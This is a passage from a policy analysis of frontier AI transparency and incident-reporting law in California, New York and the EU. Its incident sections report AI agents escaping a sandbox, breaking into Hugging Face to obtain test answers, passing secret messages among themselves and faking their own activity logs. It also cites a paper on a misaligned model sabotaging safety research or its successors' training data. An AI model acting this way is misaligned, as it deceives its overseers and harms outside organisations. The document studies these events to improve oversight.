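Anthropic had also narrowed the CB-2 threshold itself, as Mowshowitz noticed in *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of an earlier system card. The threshold had previously covered models that could significantly help people trying to make novel weapons. To meet the new one, a model had to substitute for scarce human expertise, which is harder. Anthropic described the change as a revision in its policy but as a clarification in the system card. The Opus 5.5 card uses the narrower test, since it cites the model's limited ability to "substitute for scarce human expertise". Anyone can check for such changes by comparing the documents, without access to the model.

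Outsiders are much less able to evaluate the claim about the pace of research, because it depends on Anthropic's internal measurements. Anthropic writes that external testing was consistent with its conclusion. When the company made a similar judgement about Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz objected, citing METR's recent estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by about 1.9 times, and perhaps by as much as 3. The estimate makes a confident denial hard to justify, but it doesn't refute Anthropic, because it was for a stronger internal model and its central value is just below 2.

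The September card rates the alignment risk as "low" and refers readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a separate public document from August that sets out the argument in eight numbered claims. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had rated the alignment risk from another model, Fable 5, as "very low". Readers have to consult the longer report to find out what the difference between the two ratings means.

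The cyber judgement is easier to test. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says the general public gets that model only with extra safeguards, under the name Fable 5.1. The case for releasing Opus 5.5 therefore depends heavily on its own safeguards, which outside researchers can attack through the public product. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak (a way round the safeguards that has the most serious consequences), but how reassuring this is depends on how hard people looked for one.

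Anthropic also disclosed unflattering results. When it tested models as agents without the extra protections it uses in the public product, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. SB 53 probably would not have required Anthropic to disclose this, since many malicious requests fall well short of the catastrophic risks the law covers.

### Work that a model does before release

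METR's estimate concerned a model that Anthropic was using but had not released. SB 53 required no model report on it, because the duty begins when a developer "deploys" a model, meaning makes it available to a third party. Giving a model to an outside group mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. A company can therefore use a model on important work for months before it has to publish anything about it.

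That work can affect later models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a misaligned or compromised model could manipulate safety research, insert exploitable flaws into code, or corrupt its successors' training data. A successor might then pass its release tests partly because the earlier model helped design them. Even without sabotage, internal use can change how quickly a company advances. The paper cites Anthropic's own report that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, made the company's staff four times as productive on average.

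A model can also cause harm without being released to the public. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026). The models found an unknown flaw in a server that was supposed to keep them off the internet, then used further flaws and stolen credentials to reach Hugging Face's systems. A rule that requires reports only when a model is released would not have covered that prototype. In August OpenAI asked California to add explicit duties to monitor models during training and evaluation.

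Europe's rules cover earlier stages of development. Signatories to the EU Code run lighter tests throughout a model's life at points they set in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. They must also estimate in their frameworks when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, which gives the AI Office some warning. The full model report must describe how the developer has used the model internally, including to build or test other models, but it is due only when the model goes on the market.

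### California's confidential summaries

SB 53 separately requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office.

Under a quarterly schedule, a developer can still use a new model internally for weeks before reporting on it. Suppose a developer files a summary on 31 March, starts using a stronger model to write training code on 5 April, and releases that model on 25 June. The next summary is due on 30 June. Unless the developer sends an update in between, which the law requires only "as appropriate", it will have used the model for 81 days before the state or the public receives a report on it.

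The statute doesn't list what a summary must contain or define "internal use", so a developer could argue that a model being tested, like OpenAI's prototype, is not in use. The duty covers only assessments the developer has made. The developer's framework must describe how it assesses these risks, but the statute doesn't prescribe a method or a frequency.

The enacted law makes the summaries confidential and exempts them from California's public records law. Within the office, only staff with a specific need to know may read them. The August 2025 draft of the bill, by contrast, had a provision called "Internal use assessment publication", according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025).

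Confidentiality matters more because SB 53 does not specify what the office should do with the internal-use summaries. The law requires the office to review reports of critical safety incidents and to publish anonymised information about them each year, but sets no such duties for the summaries. It also expressly allows officials to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature and the federal government, but does not mention the summaries in that provision. An official who read an alarming summary might have to work out alone what the law permits.

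### What a useful report on internal use would cover

Charnock and colleagues at the research programme MATS tried to fill in the missing contents. Their proposal covers any model that does "privileged" work inside a developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core systems, even if customers can use the same model. This is a better test than whether the model is secret, because a model's access to the training code matters more than whether it is on sale. The test might still miss a prototype that is only being tested.

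Their questions fall into four categories, and answering each has a benefit and a hazard.

| Category | What the developer would disclose | Benefit | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research; the share of internal computing they use | Outsiders can spot jumps in ability and see how fast research is becoming automated | Competitors learn the company's strategy and may speed up in response |
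| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; how much of their work experts review | Outsiders can judge how far an internal accident might spread | Competitors learn valuable methods; light supervision attracts criticism |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls; attempts to defeat them; results of misalignment tests | Experts can find weaknesses, and others can see whether the controls match the risk | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to avoid the controls |
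| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how the company responds to worrying behaviour | Outsiders can see whether the company has planned for misuse by staff and for loss of control | Companies may avoid looking for problems they would have to disclose; weak practices give competitors an excuse |

The researchers' main remedy is for companies to publish a general account and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They would start with four disclosures that they think have large benefits and few drawbacks: how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, what safety measures apply, which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, and what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. The last is probably the most useful, because a regulator can track it over time and it reveals little about how the training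 works. A company could raise this proportion by having experts approve changes without reading them, so the researchers also ask how the reviews work.

They recommend a report after every significant change in internal use and at least every 90 days. In the example above, the developer would have had to report in April, when it began using the stronger model. They prefer a standalone report to an extra section in a system card, because much internal work is unrelated to any particular release. However, a "significant change" is hard to define, and the company would decide whether one had happened.

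Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports, but they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because others can check later claims against published frameworks. That seems too optimistic. Outsiders can't compare a framework with a confidential summary, and a company that admits to a serious internal risk may face delays that a less candid competitor avoids. Independent testing, which a later section covers, would be a stronger check.

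### What developers may keep back

SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. For example, a developer that removed a model's instructions for growing a dangerous virus could write that it had removed laboratory methods to protect public safety. Readers would know that something was missing and roughly why, and an investigator who obtained the original could check whether the explanation was honest.

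This rule applies to redactions but not to omissions. Because the law requires only summaries, a developer can leave out an awkward test result without marking the gap or giving a reason. The ban on materially false or misleading statements would cover an omission that made the rest of the report deceptive, but someone would first have to discover it.

Some details belong in a confidential report because publishing them would make the harm they describe more likely. Charnock and colleagues give the example of David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator or regulator who knows about an unrepaired flaw can press the company to fix it, while a public description would help anyone trying to exploit it. Publishing the randomly selected test outputs that Europe requires would raise the same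 problem when the test is about biological weapons.

Secrecy is harder to justify when the information is only commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company could tell regulators immediately how its internal and public models are related, then publish that information after a short delay, when competitors would gain less from it. They also argue that confidentiality can make companies more willing to discuss embarrassing weaknesses. This may be true, but confidentiality also removes the pressure of public criticism, so the regulator has to apply pressure instead. A confidential report therefore works better than a public one only when its reader has the expertise to understand it and the authority to act on it. SB 53 does not guarantee that whoever reads the summaries sent to California will have either.

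A developer can also publish much about internal use without revealing sensitive details. Anthropic's August Risk Report has sections on unreleased models, the review a model goes through before internal use, and the company's monitoring of that use, including the monitoring's limitations. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies could similarly publish redacted versions of the quarterly summaries they already write. If California required them to publish these, they would also have to explain what they had cut.

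## Incident reporting and what falls below its threshold

Besides model reports and quarterly summaries, which developers can plan for, SB 53 requires them to tell the state about any "critical safety incident" soon after discovering it. In July 2026, six months after the law took effect, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

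### From discovery to the state's files

Suppose an AI agent that runs laboratory equipment escapes its developer's control and burns a technician's hand, and the developer finds out on 1 March. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident if it causes bodily injury, and sets no minimum severity. The developer has 15 days, until 16 March, to report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more later, but doesn't have to.

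The deadline is shorter, at 24 hours, when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency.

Both deadlines run from discovery, so neither starts until the developer notices the incident. A large developer must describe in its framework how it identifies incidents, but it chooses the method. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told California legislators in August that the company had gone back through 141,000 of its test logs after OpenAI's disclosure. The company found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations, and no reporting deadline could have started to run before that search.

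Developers and members of the public can submit reports through a secure portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests because the legislature found that releasing their contents could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. Officials may share the reports with other parts of government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security, but the statute's list of recipients doesn't include the company whose systems a model broke into.

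SB 53 gives the office no power to demand more information, order a repair or halt the use of a model. The office's main output will be an anonymised yearly summary, due from 2027. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to report, but only if the event met the law's definition of a reportable incident.

### Four ways to qualify

California's definition has four branches, and three of them require someone or something to have suffered harm.

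| Branch | What must happen | Is actual injury required? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm is required, apparently on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control | A frontier model escapes control | Yes, death or bodily injury |
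| Deception | A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

Under the injury requirement, the theft of a model's weights is not in itself a critical safety incident, even if criminals steal a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. It becomes one only when somebody is hurt, which may not happen until the weapon is used. The 24-hour rule doesn't help, since it covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Other laws might require the company to report the theft, but this law would not, even though it was written for this kind of danger.

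SB 53 also treats property damage inconsistently. Its whistleblower chapter defines the same term separately, and that definition includes a theft of weights that leads only to property damage. The definition helps determine which employees the law protects, so an employee could be protected because their job involves managing the risk of such a theft, even though the company would have no duty to report it.

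### Shorter deadlines in New York and Europe

New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's definition but allows 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Illinois's definitions are also similar, so the same gap around uninjured victims probably exists there.

The EU uses a broader definition. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition sets no minimum number of victims or amount of monetary damage. Under the EU Code, the reporting deadline depends on the type of event and runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

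| Event under the EU Code | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The shortest deadlines are for events that can spread while the developer is still investigating. Europe also expects the developer to send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. A regulator that receives only the single short report that California requires may never learn the cause, since developers often don't know it in the first two weeks.

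### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had reduced or switched off its models' usual safety restrictions for the hacking test that led to the July intrusion. The models apparently broke into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California State Assembly background paper for legislators, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its test.

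Two Assembly committees questioned state officials on 10 August. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the Office of Emergency Services had received any reports through its portal. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, replied that it was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. He had already told the committees that what the state knew came from the companies' voluntary disclosures. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

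Neither official identified the branch that OpenAI's case had failed, so an outsider has to apply the definition.

Three branches clearly do not apply. Nobody has reported a death or bodily injury, which the weights branch requires regardless of what the agents accessed, and which the loss-of-control branch requires even though OpenAI plainly did lose control. The law counts unsupervised cyberattacks among the sources of catastrophic risk, but the harm here was far too small for the catastrophe branch to apply.

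The deception branch is the difficult one because it requires no injury and some of the agents' behaviour seems to fit it. Mission Local reports, from METR's independent investigation, that agents left each other secret messages inside OpenAI's systems and faked parts of their own activity logs. Around 1,200 agents found the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. An agent that falsifies its own logs is deceiving the company that monitors it, in the ordinary sense of the word.

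The statute excludes only deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the exclusion appears only in the deception branch. KQED overstates the exclusion when it suggests that the law might still not apply because it "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably doesn't cover the faked logs unless OpenAI also designed the test to provoke models into deceiving the company.

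The remaining requirement is that the deception show "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to get test answers, used abilities the company already knew about, and did nothing to make a mass-casualty event more likely. On the other side, hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack on an outside company while hiding some of their activity, which is close to the law's scenario of models evading control. The second argument seems stronger if the concern is what the agents could do next time, but "materially" is vague and no court has interpreted it.

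The state also gave its view before the public evidence most relevant to the deception branch was published. Snow testified on 10 August, and METR released its findings later that month. But Snow said the office was still evaluating the law's thresholds, and nothing in the statute stops it from reconsidering the case.

Much of the public discussion has ignored the branch on deception. The Assembly's background paper describes reportable incidents as those causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Bauer-Kahan used a similar summary when she questioned Snow, and his reply did not mention deception. If a developer's lawyers read the law the same way, they might not check whether a model that deceived the company had triggered a duty to report.

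The yearly public summary covers only critical safety incidents, so the state's reading also means that the first edition could omit the most widely discussed AI safety failure of the year.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

In another of OpenAI's incidents, the company's technology gained access to an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI became aware of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

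The American deadlines don't protect foreign governments, but they give a sense of how fast OpenAI acted. OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to tell Australia, depending on when in August it found out. That is longer than New York's 72 hours and Europe's five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, but within California's 15 days if OpenAI found out on or after 26 August. California's deadline probably would not have applied, though, because access to a portal doesn't qualify unless it leads to injury or fits the deception branch.

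At least 44 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew anything. A shorter deadline would not have shortened that part of the delay. Better monitoring might have, and so might a duty to search past activity for similar cases once one is found, as Anthropic did voluntarily.

### Where to set the threshold

A high threshold lets the office concentrate on events that clearly matter and spares developers from documenting harmless mistakes. But it also excludes near misses, which caused little or no harm but could have caused a great deal. Reports of near misses are often the most useful, because they reveal a weakness while there is still time to fix it.

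Snow told legislators that OpenAI had detected similar misaligned behaviour in the weeks before its agents breached Hugging Face, but had not managed to fix it in time. Mission Local dates the first irregular activity that OpenAI acknowledged to May. It also cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not previously disclosed.

A report in May would have had a limited effect, because OpenAI already knew about the behaviour and the Office of Emergency Services could not have ordered the company to stop testing. Any benefit would have come from officials asking questions or warning others, which SB 53 does not require them to do.

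A low threshold has the opposite problem of producing too many reports. If a developer's agents carried out a million tasks a day and exceeded their permissions in one of every 10,000 (both figures are invented), there would be 100 events a day, or 36,500 a year. If an official spent half an hour on each, one developer's reports would occupy about ten full-time staff. Most would concern minor events, such as an agent opening the wrong file, and a report of a serious event could go unread among them for weeks.

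The number of reports depends heavily on the definition of a reportable incident, though. Anthropic's search roughly indicates how many a narrower definition would produce. It found three cases in 141,000 logs, or about one in 47,000, and all three involved entry into a real organisation's systems. This rate comes from one company's tests and would differ in everyday use, where agents have far more legitimate contact with outside systems, but it suggests that California could require reports of intrusions without overwhelming the office.

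### Proposals to widen reporting

OpenAI has proposed roughly this kind of definition. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 August the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. They would also need stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Constantin writes that no other major AI company had yet asked for changes to the law.

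The proposal addresses the weeks before discovery, which a reporting deadline can't shorten. It would also cover the conduct at Hugging Face, and the word "could" might bring in failed attempts. But it creates a duty to monitor, not a duty to report, so California would also have to add the new definition to the reporting section of the law to close the gap that the July intrusion exposed. Even then, the definition would exclude an attack that destroyed data without revealing any, and a model that defeated only its own developer's safeguards. Those omissions suit a company that runs many internal tests, though a narrow definition is also easier to enforce.

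Another approach is to require a report when an event raises the risk of catastrophe, whether or not it causes harm. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given developers 72 hours to report such events, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of the controls on a model. New York's legislature used similar wording in the RAISE Act before the governor's amendments brought it closer to California's law. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed it would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. He was running for Congress at the time and had reasons to think well of his own bill, but its wording supports his view.

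A test based on risk is weak because it relies on the developer's judgement. Two companies could disagree in good faith about whether the same event made a catastrophe more likely, and the one that decided it had not would avoid the work of reporting it. California's reporting rule for deception by a model already has this weakness.

A simpler amendment would delete the words about death and injury from the weights and loss-of-control branches. Every theft of a frontier model's weights would then be reportable, which seems clearly right because thefts should be rare and stolen weights could cause harm for years. The case for making the same change for loss of control is weaker. SB 53 doesn't define the phrase, and on a broad reading a developer loses control of an agent whenever the agent ignores an instruction, which would bring back the 36,500 reports.

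California could also require developers to report thefts, intrusions into outside systems and injuries within days, and to list lesser events in the quarterly summaries they already send about internal use. Officials could then look for patterns, such as a rising number of attempts to evade monitoring, without reading a separate report on each attempt. But a developer could list a serious event as a lesser one, so someone would need to check a sample of entries against the company's own records.

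### Objections to reporting near misses

The most serious objection that applies to all of these designs is that a developer can reduce what it has to report by cutting back its monitoring, since the deadline starts when it discovers an incident. A wider reporting duty alone would strengthen that incentive, which is a good reason to combine it with the monitoring duty that OpenAI proposed.

Companies also have legal reasons for caution. California has sued OpenAI, and SB 53 offers no protection against a lawsuit over something a developer has reported. A legislature could promise not to penalise a company for a near miss that it reports promptly. This would reduce the legal risk of candour, but it might also let a careless company escape the consequences of repeated failures by reporting each one on time. The legislature could make this less likely by limiting the protection to events that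 harmed nobody and withdrawing it when the company fails to fix a known fault.

Publishing a detailed account of how a model escaped its controls could help an attacker, but this security objection is weaker because SB 53 already keeps incident reports confidential.

Others may think voluntary disclosure has worked well enough. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed their incidents, and OpenAI has disclosed six more, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that the companies' accounts were probably more useful than anything SB 53 would have produced. She may well be right, since the statutory report can be a few sentences long.

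A company that discloses voluntarily also decides what to leave out. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregularities in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. It is not known how many incidents other companies have kept to themselves. KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but the developer whose model did the hacking has no comparable public duty.

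### What became of OpenAI's request

OpenAI made its request ten days before California's legislature ended its session for the year, which left almost no time to amend the law. On 4 September, Wiener and lawmakers from New York and Illinois instead called on AI companies to agree on a safety pact among themselves (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). The Assembly's privacy committee scheduled a hearing on 27 October to review SB 53's results. On 10 November, the Carnegie report by Singer, Bateman, Ziosi and others still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure. Newsom's recommendations followed eight days later and also depend on new legislation.

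New York may be able to move faster, because its new office could use its rulemaking power to ask developers to report near misses once the RAISE Act takes effect in January. The rule would have to stay within the office's powers under the act, and developers could challenge it in court.

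## Checking developers' claims and enforcing the rules

Developers write their own safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports, so someone who reads only those documents can't tell whether they are complete or selective. Auditors, outside evaluators, employees and watchdog groups can each check part of what a developer claims, but they can't fine a company or force it to hand over records. Those powers belong to the attorney general in California, who can subpoena a company and seek penalties in court, and to the Commission in the European Union, which acts through its AI Office.

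| Who checks | What they can see | Who pays them | What protects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Internal records, as far as the law or their contract gives access | Usually the company they audit | Their contract |
| Outside evaluators | How a model behaves in tests, and sometimes the developer's logs | The developer, a government or donors | Mostly their agreement with the developer |
| Employees | Daily practice, including what a report left out | The developer | SB 53 for some staff, general employment law for others |
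| Watchdog groups | Published documents and released models | Donors | Ordinary free-speech law |

### What an audit can establish

An auditor compares a developer's conduct with its promises. Suppose a framework commits staff to investigate every serious monitoring alert within 30 minutes. The auditor draws 200 of these alerts at random from the company's logs and finds that staff missed the deadline on 14, a failure rate of 7%. Nobody could work out that rate from a system card. However, the sample leaves out events that should have raised an alert and didn't. If the framework had promised only to investigate alerts "as appropriate", the auditor would have nothing to measure and the company would probably pass.

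Of the three states' frontier laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, which must be independent and take place every year starting in 2028. Yearly audits work well for things that change slowly, such as who can access the model weights or whether the risk committee meets, but less well for release decisions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1, and an auditor who comes once a year would often be examining the case for releasing a model that customers had already stopped using.

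California has begun by regulating AI auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two bills that Newsom had signed by the end of September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems and models comply with state law. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. As CBS News describes them, the laws govern how audits work but don't require frontier developers to commission them, despite the article's headline. Newsom's later recommendation that California require independent testing fits that reading, since he would have had less reason to make it if audits were already required.

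The independence standards matter because the market is small. A specialist firm that audits five frontier developers for equal fees would lose a fifth of its income if a harsh report drove one of them away. A registry of auditors helps if the state is willing to remove lenient ones. The state could also collect a fee from every large developer and assign the auditors itself, so that a company couldn't replace one it disliked.

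Federal law may also come to require audits. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* mentions a proposal in Congress that would make developers of the most powerful models submit them for independent security audits.

### Evaluators who test the model

An evaluator can find a danger that the developer never promised to look for. Irregular's hacking tests of Astra were informative whether or not OpenAI's framework mentioned them. Groups that work with several companies can also compare them, which an employee of one company can't easily do. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them.

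The developer decides how much of this an evaluator sees. METR and Redwood Research had little leverage when OpenAI limited their inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion, because no American state gives evaluators a right of access. Europe applies some pressure by requiring signatories to the EU Code to explain themselves to the AI Office if they use no outside evaluator. OpenAI and Anthropic have also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

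Relying on developers for access to models threatens evaluators' independence more than payment does. METR's stated policy has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. An evaluator that needs access to a company's future models has a reason to soften its criticism of the current ones. Researchers who test public models without permission don't depend on developers in this way, but a developer can suspend their accounts or threaten to sue them over its terms of service. Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal protection for such research in 2025, but SB 53 doesn't provide it.

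### Employees who report concerns

A researcher may know that the system card omits a worrying result, or that managers approved a release before the testers had finished. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who disclose such things, and from using contracts to silence them.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The report must go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. This part of the law does not protect employees who report to journalists.

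Employees who do qualify have a fairly strong position. An employee who sues has to show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay the employee's legal fees. Large developers must also run a channel for anonymous internal reports, send monthly updates to anyone who files one, and share the reports with their officers and directors each quarter.

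The obvious criticism is that the definition excludes most of a company's workers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the bill had sought. An engineer who maintains the servers for hacking tests may be the first to notice that agents are reaching the internet, but managing catastrophic risk isn't her job, so SB 53 probably doesn't protect her. It probably doesn't protect a contractor doing the same work either, because a contractor isn't an employee.

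"Illusion" is a slight overstatement, because California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government. The engineer would have a good case if she saw agents breaking into another company, since hacking is a crime. She would have a much weaker case if she only thought the test environment was unsafe, which is when a warning would do the most good. Deleting the job description from SB 53's definition of a covered employee would cover her. The reasonable-cause requirement would still screen out frivolous complaints.

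Europe's whistleblower rules are broader. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors, former staff, trainees and job applicants as well as employees. It is less clear how much the directive helps someone who works in San Francisco for an American parent company.

### The Midas Project's allegation

Outside watchdog groups compare a company's documents with each other and with its visible actions. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of leaving out risk assessments it had promised.

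*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, commits the company to assess each new model in four categories and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each. The categories are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and Astra in September. None of the three system cards gave a tier or had a section matching any of the four categories. The Midas Project counts at least three violations of California's SB 53.

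OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It also pointed to its voluntary Preparedness Framework, under which it had assessed the models, but the framework has no category for loss of control.

Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing from the system cards. It is less clear whether their absence breaks the law, and no court or regulator has decided. If OpenAI assigned tiers privately, it kept its promise to assign them, but it would have to explain why it left the results out of its model reports, where SB 53 requires a summary of catastrophic risk assessments. If it never assigned them, it departed from its own framework.

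OpenAI's defence is strongest on cyber offence, where its Critical level and the framework's top tier are worded almost identically, so it can argue that it made the required judgement under another name. Its defence is weakest on loss of control. Astra's system card reports relevant tests, including whether the model could evade monitoring and whether it attacked off-limits targets, and OpenAI could call those an assessment. But reporting these tests is not the same as assigning a tier, which the framework uses to determine which safeguards apply.

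The Midas Project can't take this to court under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties. The group also might not learn whether anyone had acted on its complaint. In February, a watchdog made an earlier accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed that one too. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

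Some advocacy groups have instead sued developers under a general California statute. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought with Public Citizen and two other organisations, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants. It cites incidents at several developers, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to paywalled vote-count data from Georgia. Private plaintiffs under the statute can't collect civil penalties, and they must show that they themselves lost money or property. A judge could therefore dismiss the case without deciding whether the companies behaved badly.

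### How large the penalties are

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only against large developers, as the law firm O'Melveny notes. New York's amended act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

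For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximums are:

California, one violation: $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue

European Union: 3% × $20 billion = $600 million

The €15 million figure is irrelevant to a company of this size, because it exceeds 3% of turnover only when turnover is below €500 million. At $20 billion a year, the company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes and $600 million in about 11 days.

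California's limit applies to each violation, so penalties can add up. The three violations alleged by the Midas Project would cost at most $3 million, or $12 million if a court counted each missing tier separately. Matching the European ceiling would take 600 violations at the maximum rate, though the Commission would probably impose much less than that ceiling for a first or minor breach.

A company deciding whether to break a rule would also consider its chance of getting away with it. Economists usually multiply the two:

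expected penalty = probability of punishment × size of the fine

The probability has several parts. Say there is a 40% chance that anyone discovers a violation, a 50% chance that officials then bring a case, and a 50% chance that they win. These figures are invented, but they give

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1

so the expected penalty is $100,000 in California and, at the maximum, $60 million in Europe. Now suppose that skipping a round of tests would save the company $5 million. California's fine wouldn't deter it even if punishment were certain. The European maximum would deter it at any probability above 0.83%, which is $5 million divided by $600 million.

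An audit mostly changes the chance that a violation is discovered. If it raised that chance from 40% to 80%, the expected penalty would double, but in California it would rise only from $100,000 to $200,000. California has too little checking and its fines are too small, and better checking and larger fines work best together.

The calculation leaves out other consequences of breaking a commitment. A company that does so may lose customers or staff, face other lawsuits, or provoke stricter laws, and any of these could cost more than $1 million. The calculation also leaves out that many people at these companies want to follow the rules. A larger fine for breaking a framework would give lawyers even more reason to write a vague one, so a legislature that raised the fine would also need to specify what a framework must promise.

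### California's investigation and lawsuit

California has now taken OpenAI to court, though not to collect penalties under SB 53. The case grew out of the Hugging Face intrusion. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more openness from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. He issued a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoena also covered other incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing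 information.

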